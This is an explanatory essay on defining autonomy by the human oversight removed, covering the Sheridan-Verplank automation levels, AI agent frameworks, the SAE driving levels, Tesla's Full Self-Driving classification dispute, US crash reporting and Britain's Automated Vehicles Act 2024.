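# Defining AI autonomy by the human oversight removed

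## What it means to define autonomy by the oversight removed

When engineers and lawmakers call a machine autonomous, they mean that it acts without people. It may do so because it is good enough at its task to need no help, or because nobody controls, watches or checks it any more. A capability-based definition judges a system's autonomy by what it can do, regardless of the checks on it, while an oversight-based definition judges it by which human checks have been removed. Both kinds of definition appear in driving law, weapons policy and the frameworks that researchers and firms write for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal.

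*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) uses "self-sufficiency" for autonomy in the sense of capability, and cites the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a room with no assistance. It uses "self-directedness" for autonomy in the sense of freedom from outside control, and illustrates it with a machine that had little of it, the Mars rover that NASA engineers controlled tightly. If autonomy is defined by the oversight removed, a payment program could count as autonomous once it sends money without a clerk agreeing to each transfer. Even a very crude program, such as a bank's standing order, would qualify.

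A machine can be self-sufficient without being self-directed. Johnson and colleagues describe a computer that finds the options, picks one and carries it out, but only when a person requests or approves each of those steps. It is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency because it does all of the work, but it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness because a person initiates every step.

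### What each kind of oversight can stop

People check machines in four main ways. One is control, in which a person performs the task or directs each step of it. Because no step happens without the person, control stops any action the person recognises as harmful. It doesn't prevent the person's own mistakes, and it works poorly for fast tasks. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, says that everyone has a lag of about half a second between nerve and muscle. She gives this as one reason to let computers handle routine flying and driving skills where the sensors are reliable enough.

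Monitoring means that a person watches the system as it acts and can step in at once. This works when harm builds up slowly enough for the person to notice and react, as when a car drifts out of its lane. Monitoring cannot stop a bank transfer that is over in a fraction of a second. Monitoring a machine that rarely fails also means watching for hours while nothing goes wrong, and Cummings reports that people find it very difficult to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

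With approval, the system may not take an action until a person agrees to it, so approval can stop even an instant, irreversible action. But it covers only the actions that somebody thought to list as needing approval, and the approver can judge only what the screen shows, in the time available. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the strike. With less time, the group argues, human judgment should be presumed unreliable in many operational settings. The group proposes this minimum for strikes, and checking a contract would take longer.

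An audit comes last, when a person examines what the system has already done. It is too late to prevent the action, but the damage can sometimes be reversed, as when a supplier refunds a mistaken payment, though not after a missile has hit. When the damage can't be reversed, an audit can only help prevent similar errors, so it is more useful against many small harms than against a single large one.

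### The ten levels of automation

The best-known ranking of such arrangements comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. Nobody then knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for that work, so they laid out the intermediate ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Their table ran to three pages, and most later writers use the condensed list in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). The last column of the version below translates each level into the four kinds of oversight.

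| Level | What the computer does | What check the person keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Control |
| 2 | Lists every option | Control |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few options | Control, over a shortened list |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Control, with advice |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | Monitoring, with a deadline |
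| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Audit |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Audit on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Audit at the computer's discretion |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | None |

From level 5 upwards, the ranking no longer depends on the computer's skill. Suppose the computer on an undersea vehicle decides to close a valve. At every level from 5 to 10, it can choose the same valve for the same reasons and close it equally well. If the person says nothing, the valve stays open at level 5 but closes at level 6. At level 7 the person can't prevent the closure but is told about it. At level 8 the person finds out only by asking, at level 9 only if the computer decides to tell them, and at level 10 the computer doesn't tell them at all. In effect, then, the upper half of the scale defines autonomy by the oversight removed. Cummings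 reads the scale in much this way, as a ranking of who has the authority to make the final decision, with the human increasingly out of the loop. Levels 2 to 4 also depend partly on skill, since a computer has to be able to produce, filter and compare options before it can offer them.

The value of the timed veto at level 6 depends entirely on how much time the human has. In the 1978 table the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but in the list from 2000 the time is "restricted". The original table also breaks every level down into functions, such as requesting options, approving an action and starting it. Johnson and colleagues noticed that it contains no function for stopping, even though the wording of level 6 implies a person who follows events and can halt them.

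They also doubt that the levels form a true order. At level 3 the person still chooses, but if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, the computer already holds much of the power. A larger human share also does not always improve results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which performance was significantly worse when the operator and the system generated options together than when either did so alone.

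The full title of the 1978 table also restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", a limit that matters a good deal for AI agents. An agent that books a trip takes dozens of steps. It may search for flights at level 10 and pay for them at level 5, so no single level describes the whole task. Johnson and colleagues go further, arguing that virtually any machine is fully autonomous at a task defined narrowly enough. A self-driving car that cannot cope with traffic is fully autonomous at following an empty road. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

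*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces its autonomy levels to Sheridan and Verplank and cites the SAE levels of driving automation as the model for how such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. It adopts the five levels of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which rank agents by the role left to the user. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces a four-class version from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the lowest class, the system only makes recommendations. In the second it acts if a human approves, in the third it acts unless a human stops it, and in the highest it acts with no human involvement. These classes correspond roughly to Sheridan and Verplank's levels 4, 5, 6 and 10. Levels 7 to 9 have no counterpart, so an agent that reports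 everything it has done would seem to share the top class with an agent that reports nothing.

### Tracking risk and resisting gaming

A classification that decides which rules apply should track risk, so that the systems it ranks as more autonomous are the ones likely to do more harm. It should also resist gaming, meaning that a developer, operator or state cannot change a system's classification without changing the risk the system poses. Tying rules to a classification creates an incentive to game it. Under the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, for example, higher autonomy levels call for stricter controls, so a firm saves money if it can get its agent classified at a lower level.

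When autonomy is defined by the oversight removed, the easy way to lower a system's autonomy rating is to add a human check that does not work. Nominal oversight is a human check that exists in the design, the contract or the rules, whether or not it works. Effective oversight is a human check that would catch and stop a harmful action in time. A person classifying the system can usually confirm nominal oversight by reading documents or looking for an approval button. Confirming effective oversight requires finding out how often the check catches errors, using records of past errors or a test with planted ones.

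The size of the gap shows up in a simple calculation, with figures invented for illustration. An agent pays 1,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them wrong, and each wrong payment costs the firm 2,000 euros. The expected monthly loss is

expected loss = actions × error rate × (1 − chance of being caught in time) × loss per error

With no check, the agent makes ten wrong payments a month and the firm loses 20,000 euros. The table compares this with three other arrangements.

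| Error rate | Human check | Share of errors caught | Expected monthly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 0% | 20,000 euros |
| 1% | Approver who reads the invoices | 60% | 8,000 euros |
| 1% | Approver who clicks without reading | 0% | 20,000 euros |
| 0.1% | None | 0% | 2,000 euros |

A definition based only on whether an approval step exists puts the agent in the same class with either approver, although one saves the firm 12,000 euros a month and the other saves nothing. A firm could hire the clicking approver and move its agent into a less autonomous class without reducing its risk. This would game the definition, even if the firm didn't intend to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists the prevention of "meaningless approvals" among its open questions.

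The last row shows a different problem for oversight-based definitions. Under these definitions, the unchecked agent with a 0.1% error rate is more autonomous, and it is also four times safer than the worse agent with a conscientious approver. The approver would have to catch 90% of the worse agent's errors to make the two equally safe.

Oversight still affects risk. With the same approver, who catches 60% of bad invoices, the better agent's expected loss falls from 2,000 euros to 800. Removing a check can also change the other terms of the formula. An agent that never waits for an approver can work faster, and if the firm lets it pay 10,000 invoices a month instead of 1,000, the expected loss returns to 20,000 euros. The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, but an approver who sees one bad invoice in a thousand probably reads less carefully than one who sees ten, so the formula may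 overstate the benefit of approval.

Firms make such changes in places that are easy to overlook. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how the law treats agents, locates an agent's autonomy in its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), its permissions to call outside services, the isolation of the environment it runs in, and the code that links its steps together. It argues that rules with imprecise definitions cannot reach these mechanisms. An approval requirement may be a few lines of that code, which a developer can add or delete in an afternoon without changing the model's abilities.

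### What evaluators of agents measure

Lassiter and Bent, two Duke University researchers who compiled a compendium of agent definitions and metrics, found that most evaluations of AI agents' autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that yield a score. This is their judgment from surveying the literature, and they give no count. They contrast this practice with the argument in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a designer can choose how much an agent involves its user independently of how capable the agent is, so a benchmark score alone cannot show how autonomous the agent is.

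The example given of a capability-based evaluation, a five-level scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the SAE driving levels in 2025, is less clear-cut than the finding. The levels rise with the share of tasks the system can perform, from a single task to all of them, but the description of level 2 also requires the principal, the person on whose behalf the system acts, to stay engaged and ready to take control. The scale rests on the assumption that the person withdraws as the system becomes able to do more. In practice, a firm can keep an approver on a very capable agent or leave a poor one unattended.

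*OS-MAP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, shows how a definition of autonomy can slide from oversight to capability. Its five automation levels seem to describe oversight because they are based on how human and agent divide the work, but an agent reaches a level by doing well on its tasks. The test has 416 tasks in 15 applications, sorted by level, and only a small subset of agents reach the level that requires adapting to unpredictable events. In the invoice example, a result like this would help estimate the error rate but not the chance of catching an error.

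The safety metrics that Lassiter and Bent collect come closer to the question. One defines risk as the probability that an agent breaks a set constraint multiplied by the expected severity of the breach. Scored on the agent alone, and with every wrong payment rated at the maximum severity of 1, the two invoice agents would get 0.01 and 0.001, no matter who, if anyone, was checking them. Another metric, the human intervention rate, does take the supervisor into account by measuring how often a person has to step in through manual approval, a rollback or some other correction. If every approval counts as stepping in, the rate is 100% whether the clerk reads all 1,000 invoices or clicks through them without reading.

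## The SAE driving levels: who drives, who watches and who takes over

The driving levels that some AI agent frameworks take as their model come from SAE International, an association of engineers. They run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where a system can drive wherever a person could. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. The committee that wrote it avoids the word "autonomous" because some people use it for level 5 alone and others for every level. Some American states nevertheless define an autonomous vehicle in law as roughly one at level 3 or above, so a carmaker that can call its product level 2 avoids their rules for autonomous vehicles.

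### The driving task, its fallback and its limits

The levels divide the dynamic driving task (DDT), which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, signalling and planning manoeuvres such as overtaking. It also includes noticing and reacting to pedestrians, traffic lights and other cars, which J3016 calls object and event detection and response (OEDR). Choosing where and when to travel is not part of the task, so a navigation app that picks the route does not raise a car's level.

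Fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches conditions it was not designed for. Someone or something must then either keep driving or bring the car to a stable stop, for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. J3016 treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. A system may drive well in a traffic jam and still be unable to get off the road when a sensor breaks.

A feature's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it was designed for. These can include road types, speeds, weather, times of day and places. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

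The levels apply to individual features, so one car might offer cruise control at level 1, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and a parking feature at level 4. The car's level at any moment is that of whichever feature is switched on.

### What the person stops doing at each level

| Level | What the system does | What the person stops doing | What the person must still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
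| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Nothing | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | One of those two | The other, while watching the road and the system |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Both | Watch the road and the system, and step in at once |
| 3 | Drives within its domain | Watching | Take over when the system asks or something obviously breaks |
| 4 | Drives within its domain and handles its own fallback | Standing by | Nothing while the feature is on |
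| 5 | Does the same wherever a person could drive | Driving outside the domain | Nothing while the feature is on |

Level 0, named "no driving automation", still includes some automatic features. Automatic emergency braking belongs there because it acts only for a moment, and old-fashioned cruise control does because it holds a speed without reacting to other traffic. At level 1 the driver hands over either the steering or the speed. A familiar example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front.

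At level 2 the system handles both steering and speed, but it recognises only some of the objects and events it meets, so the driver has to keep watching and respond to the rest. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

At level 3, the person no longer has to monitor the driving, as they do at level 2. They only have to be receptive, which SAE International compares to noticing a fire alarm without having watched for it. When a level 3 system reaches its limits, it signals the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person must also react to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, but not to a subtle one, such as the glass falling out of a side mirror. Britain's statutory test for self-driving also depends on whether anyone has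 to monitor the driving.

Level 4 removes the human fallback that level 3 relies on. If the person is asleep when the motorway ends, a level 4 car parks itself. It may still prompt the person to drive on to the destination, but safety doesn't depend on their response. The person can also lose some power to intervene, because J3016 allows a level 4 system to delay returning control, for instance until it has steered the car out of a tightly spaced convoy.

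Level 5 differs from level 4 in where the system can drive, which is a matter of capability. The person's role is the same wherever both systems work, since the occupants are passengers in either case. SAE International acknowledges that the person's role and the driving conditions are independent, and that it merged them into one scale for simplicity. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades, while a level 3 feature for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather needs much better technology. The committee therefore denies that level 4 is "better" than level 3 and says that the numbers are not a ranking by merit or sophistication. Using them to rank risk goes beyond what the committee claims for the scale.

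### Levels follow the maker's design intent

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the finished product to do, because SAE International considers it impossible to devise a set of tests that would determine the level. A level 5 feature remains at level 5 even if it encounters a road it cannot handle. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and a level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the "fallback-ready user". The levels therefore describe the oversight people are supposed to provide, which may differ from what they actually do.

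The rule is useful because companies developing driverless taxis usually test them with a person behind the wheel. If that person's presence determined the level, these prototypes would all be level 2. J3016 explicitly calls it "incorrect" to classify a level 4 design as level 2 just because a test driver supervises it.

But the rule relies on the company to report its intentions honestly. The roles also depend partly on the maker's instructions to users. A carmaker can change drivers' official role by adding a sentence to the manual telling them to watch the road, even though the software drives exactly as before. The added sentence reduces the risk only if drivers obey it.

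### Tesla's level 2 classification

Tesla has sold a package called Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016, and in 2020 it began letting selected customers try a beta version on city streets. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying autonomous vehicles, but Tesla told the DMV that FSD did not need them.

In a November 2020 letter, quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In a December letter, reproduced in part by the Canadian news site The Deep Dive, Tesla wrote that it did not expect improvements in object and event detection and response (OEDR), or other changes, that would make the system responsible for the entire driving task. Even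 the final release would therefore stay at level 2.

The DMV asked again in March 2021 because Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was publicly predicting level 5 by the end of the year. According to a memo in records released by the California DMV (2021), 824 vehicles were then in the trial, 753 with employees and 71 with other people. CJ Moore, speaking for Tesla's engineers, said that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at level 2. Moore said the cars would have to go one or two million miles per driver interaction to reach higher levels. J3016 contains no such threshold. Moore was in effect describing how capable the system would have to be before Tesla could remove the driver.

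The level 2 label spared Tesla much of what the California DMV's testing rules required of companies such as Waymo and Zoox. Those companies used professionally trained drivers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022). They also reported every crash and every "disengagement", meaning a moment when the system failed or met a situation that required the driver to step in. The state publishes the crash reports, which also cover accidents under manual control, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). Tesla tested with its own customers instead. It had 32 vehicles registered with the DMV but routinely reported few or no autonomous miles, according to the technology news site TechStory.

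The DMV initially accepted Tesla's position after consulting engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, and watching demonstrations of the software. In one demonstration, the car could not safely complete the whole task of driving on its own. Under this reasoning, the list of things the software could not detect helped Tesla stay outside the rules for testing, even though it might have been a reason for closer supervision.

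Critics used J3016's own text to dispute the classification. In JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in vehicle safety, pointed to Tesla's own description of FSD as a system "designed to be able to conduct short and long distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat. They argued that design intent decides the level, and that Tesla's intent was level 4 however badly the beta performed. They added that Tesla's November letter discussed only what the software could currently do. Steven Shladover, a research engineer in the Berkeley group that had advised the DMV, also told the Los Angeles Times that Tesla had made clear its intent to build autonomous driving.

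In its letters, however, Tesla treated the city-streets software as one feature and said that "true autonomous features", at level 3 and above, would come later through a separate development process, as Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2* (2021) reported. J3016 classifies features one at a time, so a company can coherently intend level 2 for today's product and level 4 for its successor. But Tesla delivers both as software updates to the same car under the same name. In the record from 2020 and 2021, Tesla's advertising seems to fit the critics' interpretation better, and its letters seem to fit Tesla's. J3016 has no procedure for deciding which of a company's statements expresses its real intent.

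Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, took a middle position in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021). He distinguished a system's functional level, what its developer thinks it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. He agreed with Tesla that FSD was functionally level 2, but thought the testing law should still apply because Tesla was using public roads to develop something more ambitious. He also conceded that the critics' case had a weakness, because the version of J3016 that California's regulations cited did not yet contain the sentence about test drivers.

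The legal dispute was over California's definition of autonomous technology as technology capable of driving "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Read literally, this excludes any car that still needs a safety driver, and therefore nearly every car that needs testing. Uber had relied on this reading in 2016, and Smith, in *Uber must follow California's laws*, called its argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable". He argued that such a car can drive without monitoring, but not yet safely. The DMV's reading kept a system out of the testing rules because it drove badly, which Smith saw as the reason for having those rules. Smith's reading ties the rules more closely to risk and gives a company less to gain from stressing its product's faults.

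Widen and Koopman had argued that Tesla needed permits if it intended level 4, and that its advertising was misleading if it did not. California eventually pursued the second charge. In December 2025, the state's DMV ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers, as announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The evidence included the same sentence about trips with no action by the driver that Widen and Koopman had read as proof of level 4 intent. The department treated it as a false claim about a driver-assistance system. An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension. By then the company had renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

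The department's decision left the level 2 classification in place, and the courts have not replaced it. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue Tesla as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* (2026) reports that the judges found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. That reason is unrelated to who was driving. A month earlier, Tesla had settled a lawsuit over an Autopilot crash with a fire truck shortly before a jury could decide it, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case Right Before A Jury Could Weigh In* (2026).

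### Robotaxis without anyone in the driver's seat

Tesla's robotaxi service goes further than FSD in customers' cars, because Tesla has been removing the human monitors. Musk announced their removal from the cars in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. Seven months later, two weeks of observations by the founder of the website Robotaxi Tracker suggested that the whole Austin fleet was running without them, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行*. On September 3 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven over a million "unsupervised" miles, meaning miles with no safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July, as James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

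In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous analyst Motorhead (2026) counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports, and questioned Tesla's claim to level 4 on that basis. Whether the objection holds depends on what the operators did. J3016 allows a level 4 car to receive remote assistance. For example, a person may look through its cameras and tell it that the object ahead is only an empty bag, while the car goes on driving itself. A remote person who brakes or steers is a driver. A system that relies on such a person for its fallback, even occasionally, is at level 3, though a passenger might not notice the difference.

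The mileage so far is weak evidence about safety. Tesla's head of AI reported "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 miles, according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, but that claim depends heavily on what counts as "notable". American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.01 deaths in a million miles. A million miles is also only just the lower end of the distance that Moore said cars should cover per driver interaction.

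### How the United States counts crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving driving automation since 2021. Its standing order covers many minor collisions as well as serious ones at levels 3 to 5, but at level 2 it covers only crashes with serious consequences, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag. It does not cover level 1 features. A level 2 label therefore reduces a company's federal reporting duties, whereas in California it removed the state's testing duties altogether.

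Under the order, a crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. If the order counted only crashes in which the system was still on at impact, a crash could be attributed to the driver because the system had handed back control just before. In 2022, NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles and similar obstacles, and found that on average Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact.

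The 30-second rule is hard to game because it depends on what the system was doing, regardless of who was formally responsible. However, it also includes crashes the system had no part in, such as one where the driver took over 20 seconds earlier and then ran a red light. Reporting is also uneven between makers. A company whose cars automatically send it data learns of crashes that another company may never hear about, so raw totals are a poor way to compare makers.

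### Whether people can monitor

Level 2 is safe only if drivers notice what the system misses, and laboratory research gives reasons to doubt that they will. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. As automation increased, people and machines together did better at routine work, and the people's workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, however, performance was worse at the higher degrees, and people had a poorer understanding of what was going on. These problems appeared mainly once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, and a level 2 car is well past that point. The experiments included simulated process control and similar laboratory tasks, so applying the result to driving takes some inference,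 but the result fits Cummings's point about fading attention.

NHTSA's crash files support the same conclusion. In an Autopilot investigation that closed in 2024, the agency identified 211 crashes in which a Tesla drove into a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. It could establish how long the hazard had been visible for 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of those the driver had at least five seconds to see it.

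The problem extends beyond Tesla. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026 into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. A stopped vehicle in the lane ahead is among the easiest hazards for a person monitoring the road to spot.

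Professional safety monitors miss things too. Avride's driverless cars had 16 crashes in Texas, each with a monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* (2026). The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and struck objects partly blocking the lane. Only one crash caused an injury, which was minor, and Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles in August 2026. The crashes show that a monitor can fail, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of crashes that monitors prevented.

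The latest crash totals for Tesla's driver assistance are harder to interpret. Motorhead counted 950 crashes in which airbags inflated in the first nine months of 2026, 414 of them off the highway. The percentage increases in the analysis imply about 350 such crashes in the same months of 2025. Tesla's customers would have had to drive roughly 2.7 times as far for the crash rate to stay level, but the analyst finds that mileage grew by less than that. The share of miles driven on city streets, which are harder to drive, also rose from 36% to 42%. Tesla maintains that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Neither comparison isolates the effect of drivers' monitoring. A higher crash rate could come from worse software, harder roads or drivers who have stopped paying attention, and the totals cannot separate these causes.

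### The gap at level 3

At level 3 the person no longer watches but must still take over in time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long this takes by asking 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at intervals, at 70 miles per hour and with no emergency. Drivers with nothing else to do took a median of about 4.6 seconds, and those who had been reading took about 6.1. The spread matters more than the medians, because the slowest driver took nearly 26 seconds and travelled about 800 metres in that time.

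Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, compared 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. But a fast takeover is not necessarily a good one, because a driver can have both hands on the wheel before working out why the car requested a takeover.

J3016 requires the system to request a takeover early enough for the person to respond, but specifies only "at least several seconds". That would have been enough for most of the drivers in the simulator but far too short for the slowest. A designer has to choose a warning time without knowing who will be in the seat or what that person will be doing. The system also has to predict its own failure, which is easiest for events such as the end of a motorway and hardest for a sudden fault.

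Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level scale, and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to level 3 before many such cars were on the road. Their article, *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2018), examines ways to improve the definition. Any improved definition has to specify what the car does when nobody responds to its request to take over. J3016 mentions a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the car stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights, but treats it as optional and outside the levels. A car can therefore be level 3 whether or not it stops when its user is asleep.

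Requiring the car to stop would close the most serious part of the gap. But stopping in a live motorway lane is itself dangerous, and a car that could always reach somewhere safer would meet the definition of level 4. Regulators could at least test a compulsory stop on a track, which they cannot do with a maker's expectation that the person in the seat will respond.

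## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: no one controlling and no one monitoring

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* obliges ministers to require that a car cope safely when nobody responds to its request to take over, which J3016 leaves optional at level 3. The Act sets one legal threshold instead of using the SAE levels. Once a car crosses it, responsibility for how the car drives passes from the person in the seat to a company.

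Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if it is "controlled not by an individual but by equipment of the vehicle" and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". Control means control of the vehicle's motion, so a passenger who picks the destination does not control it. Equipment includes software, as well as electronics outside the car that interact with it.

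The Act defines autonomy almost entirely by the absence of human oversight. A car meets the definition if no person is controlling or monitoring it, regardless of how well it drives.

### The self-driving test

Meeting the definition doesn't give a company any rights. The company gets those only if the car passes what the Act calls the self-driving test and the government authorises it.

Under the Act's test, the carmaker must have intended a feature to let the car travel autonomously, with nobody controlling or monitoring it. J3016 also uses design intent to settle the level, but the Act further requires that the car be capable of travelling that way "safely and legally". Safely means to an acceptably safe standard, and legally means with an acceptably low risk of doing something that would be a traffic offence, or would earn a penalty charge, if a person were driving. The test applies only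 within the feature's intended domain, so a car with a feature built for motorways in daylight need not be able to drive itself through a village at night.

The transport secretary then decides whether the car passes and may authorise a single vehicle or a whole type. The authorisation lists each self-driving feature, where and when it may operate, how to switch it on and off, and whether it needs a person who can take over. If the car later runs a red light, the transport secretary has grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

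The Act therefore uses oversight to define autonomy and capability to decide whether to permit it. If no one will be monitoring the car, the Act requires proof that it can drive without being monitored. Because the Act doesn't treat autonomy as a measure of danger, it avoids much of the problem with the invoice agents, where an oversight-based definition ranked the safer agent as more autonomous.

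People disagreed about how safe the car must be. The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. Of the 89 respondents on this question, 24 wanted automated vehicles to be safer than the average human driver, 22 as safe as a competent and careful driver, and five as safe as a driver who doesn't cause accidents. The rest proposed variations. In their joint report of January 2022, the commissions concluded that the choice was political. Parliament chose a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average, which includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy or distracted.

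In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the principles for applying this standard, the Department for Transport proposed judging cars by their behaviour, such as how they perceive hazards and interact with other road users. Examiners can test behaviour before a car goes on sale, whereas measuring crash rates takes many miles of driving. The department cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, but notes that the result comes from one operator and may not apply in Britain.

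The draft principles don't address the handover from car to person, which the department leaves to other rules. This omission is awkward because takeover times vary so widely. The government also saw no need for a separate principle on driving without human monitoring or control, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). That omission matters less, because section 1 already makes driving without human monitoring or control part of the test.

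### Who answers for the driving

The Law Commissions tied liability to monitoring because people find it harder to watch a task than to do it, which the commissions called the "problem of passivity". They accepted that the technology forms a continuum and that a very good driver-assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one, but they still wanted a sharp legal line. They argued that once people have permission to look away from the road, the law cannot fairly blame them for failing to notice something on it.

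The Act calls the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car the "user-in-charge" if an authorised feature is switched on and the person is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it.

| Situation | What the person must do | Who answers for the way the car drives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No authorised feature is on | Drive, or watch and be ready to step in | The driver |
| An authorised feature is on, with a user-in-charge | Respond if the car demands it | The authorised company |
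| The time for taking over has run out | Drive | The person, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response |
| An authorised feature is on, with no user-in-charge | Nothing | The authorised company, with a licensed operator handling problems on the journey |

The user-in-charge commits no speeding offence if the car speeds while they are reading email on its built-in screen. The immunity covers only the manner of driving. It does not protect someone who is drunk or unlicensed, leaves the car parked illegally, or fails to pay a toll. It also lapses if the user has tampered with the car to run the feature outside its authorised area. In court, the person has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so a case could depend on a reliable record of when the feature was on. A 2018 law lets anyone the car injures claim from its insurer without proving fault.

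A car that needs its user to take back control issues a "transition demand" with a time limit. Ministers must require, as far as practicable, that users, including those with disabilities, can perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely until the time is up, then give another alert. The user's immunity ends at that moment, whether or not they have taken the wheel.

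The commissions chose not to set the length of this period. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of 10 seconds, which is less than the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed. If the user doesn't respond, the commissions expected the car at least to stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. They did not insist that it always leave the live lane, because some British motorways have no hard shoulder and even a human driver could not always do so.

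The commissions expected users to notice less without prompting than J3016 does. J3016 relies on the user to respond to a burst tyre, which the commissions thought unrealistic because even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard. In the United States, 612 people died in crashes involving burst tyres in 2019. The commissions had similar doubts about a French rule requiring users to make way for emergency vehicles. They warned that a list of things the user should notice could easily turn into a list of things the car can't do, and makers could then blame users for the car's failures. They recommended that a feature should count as self-driving only if it is safe even when the user responds only to a clear and timely transition demand.

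### What companies take on

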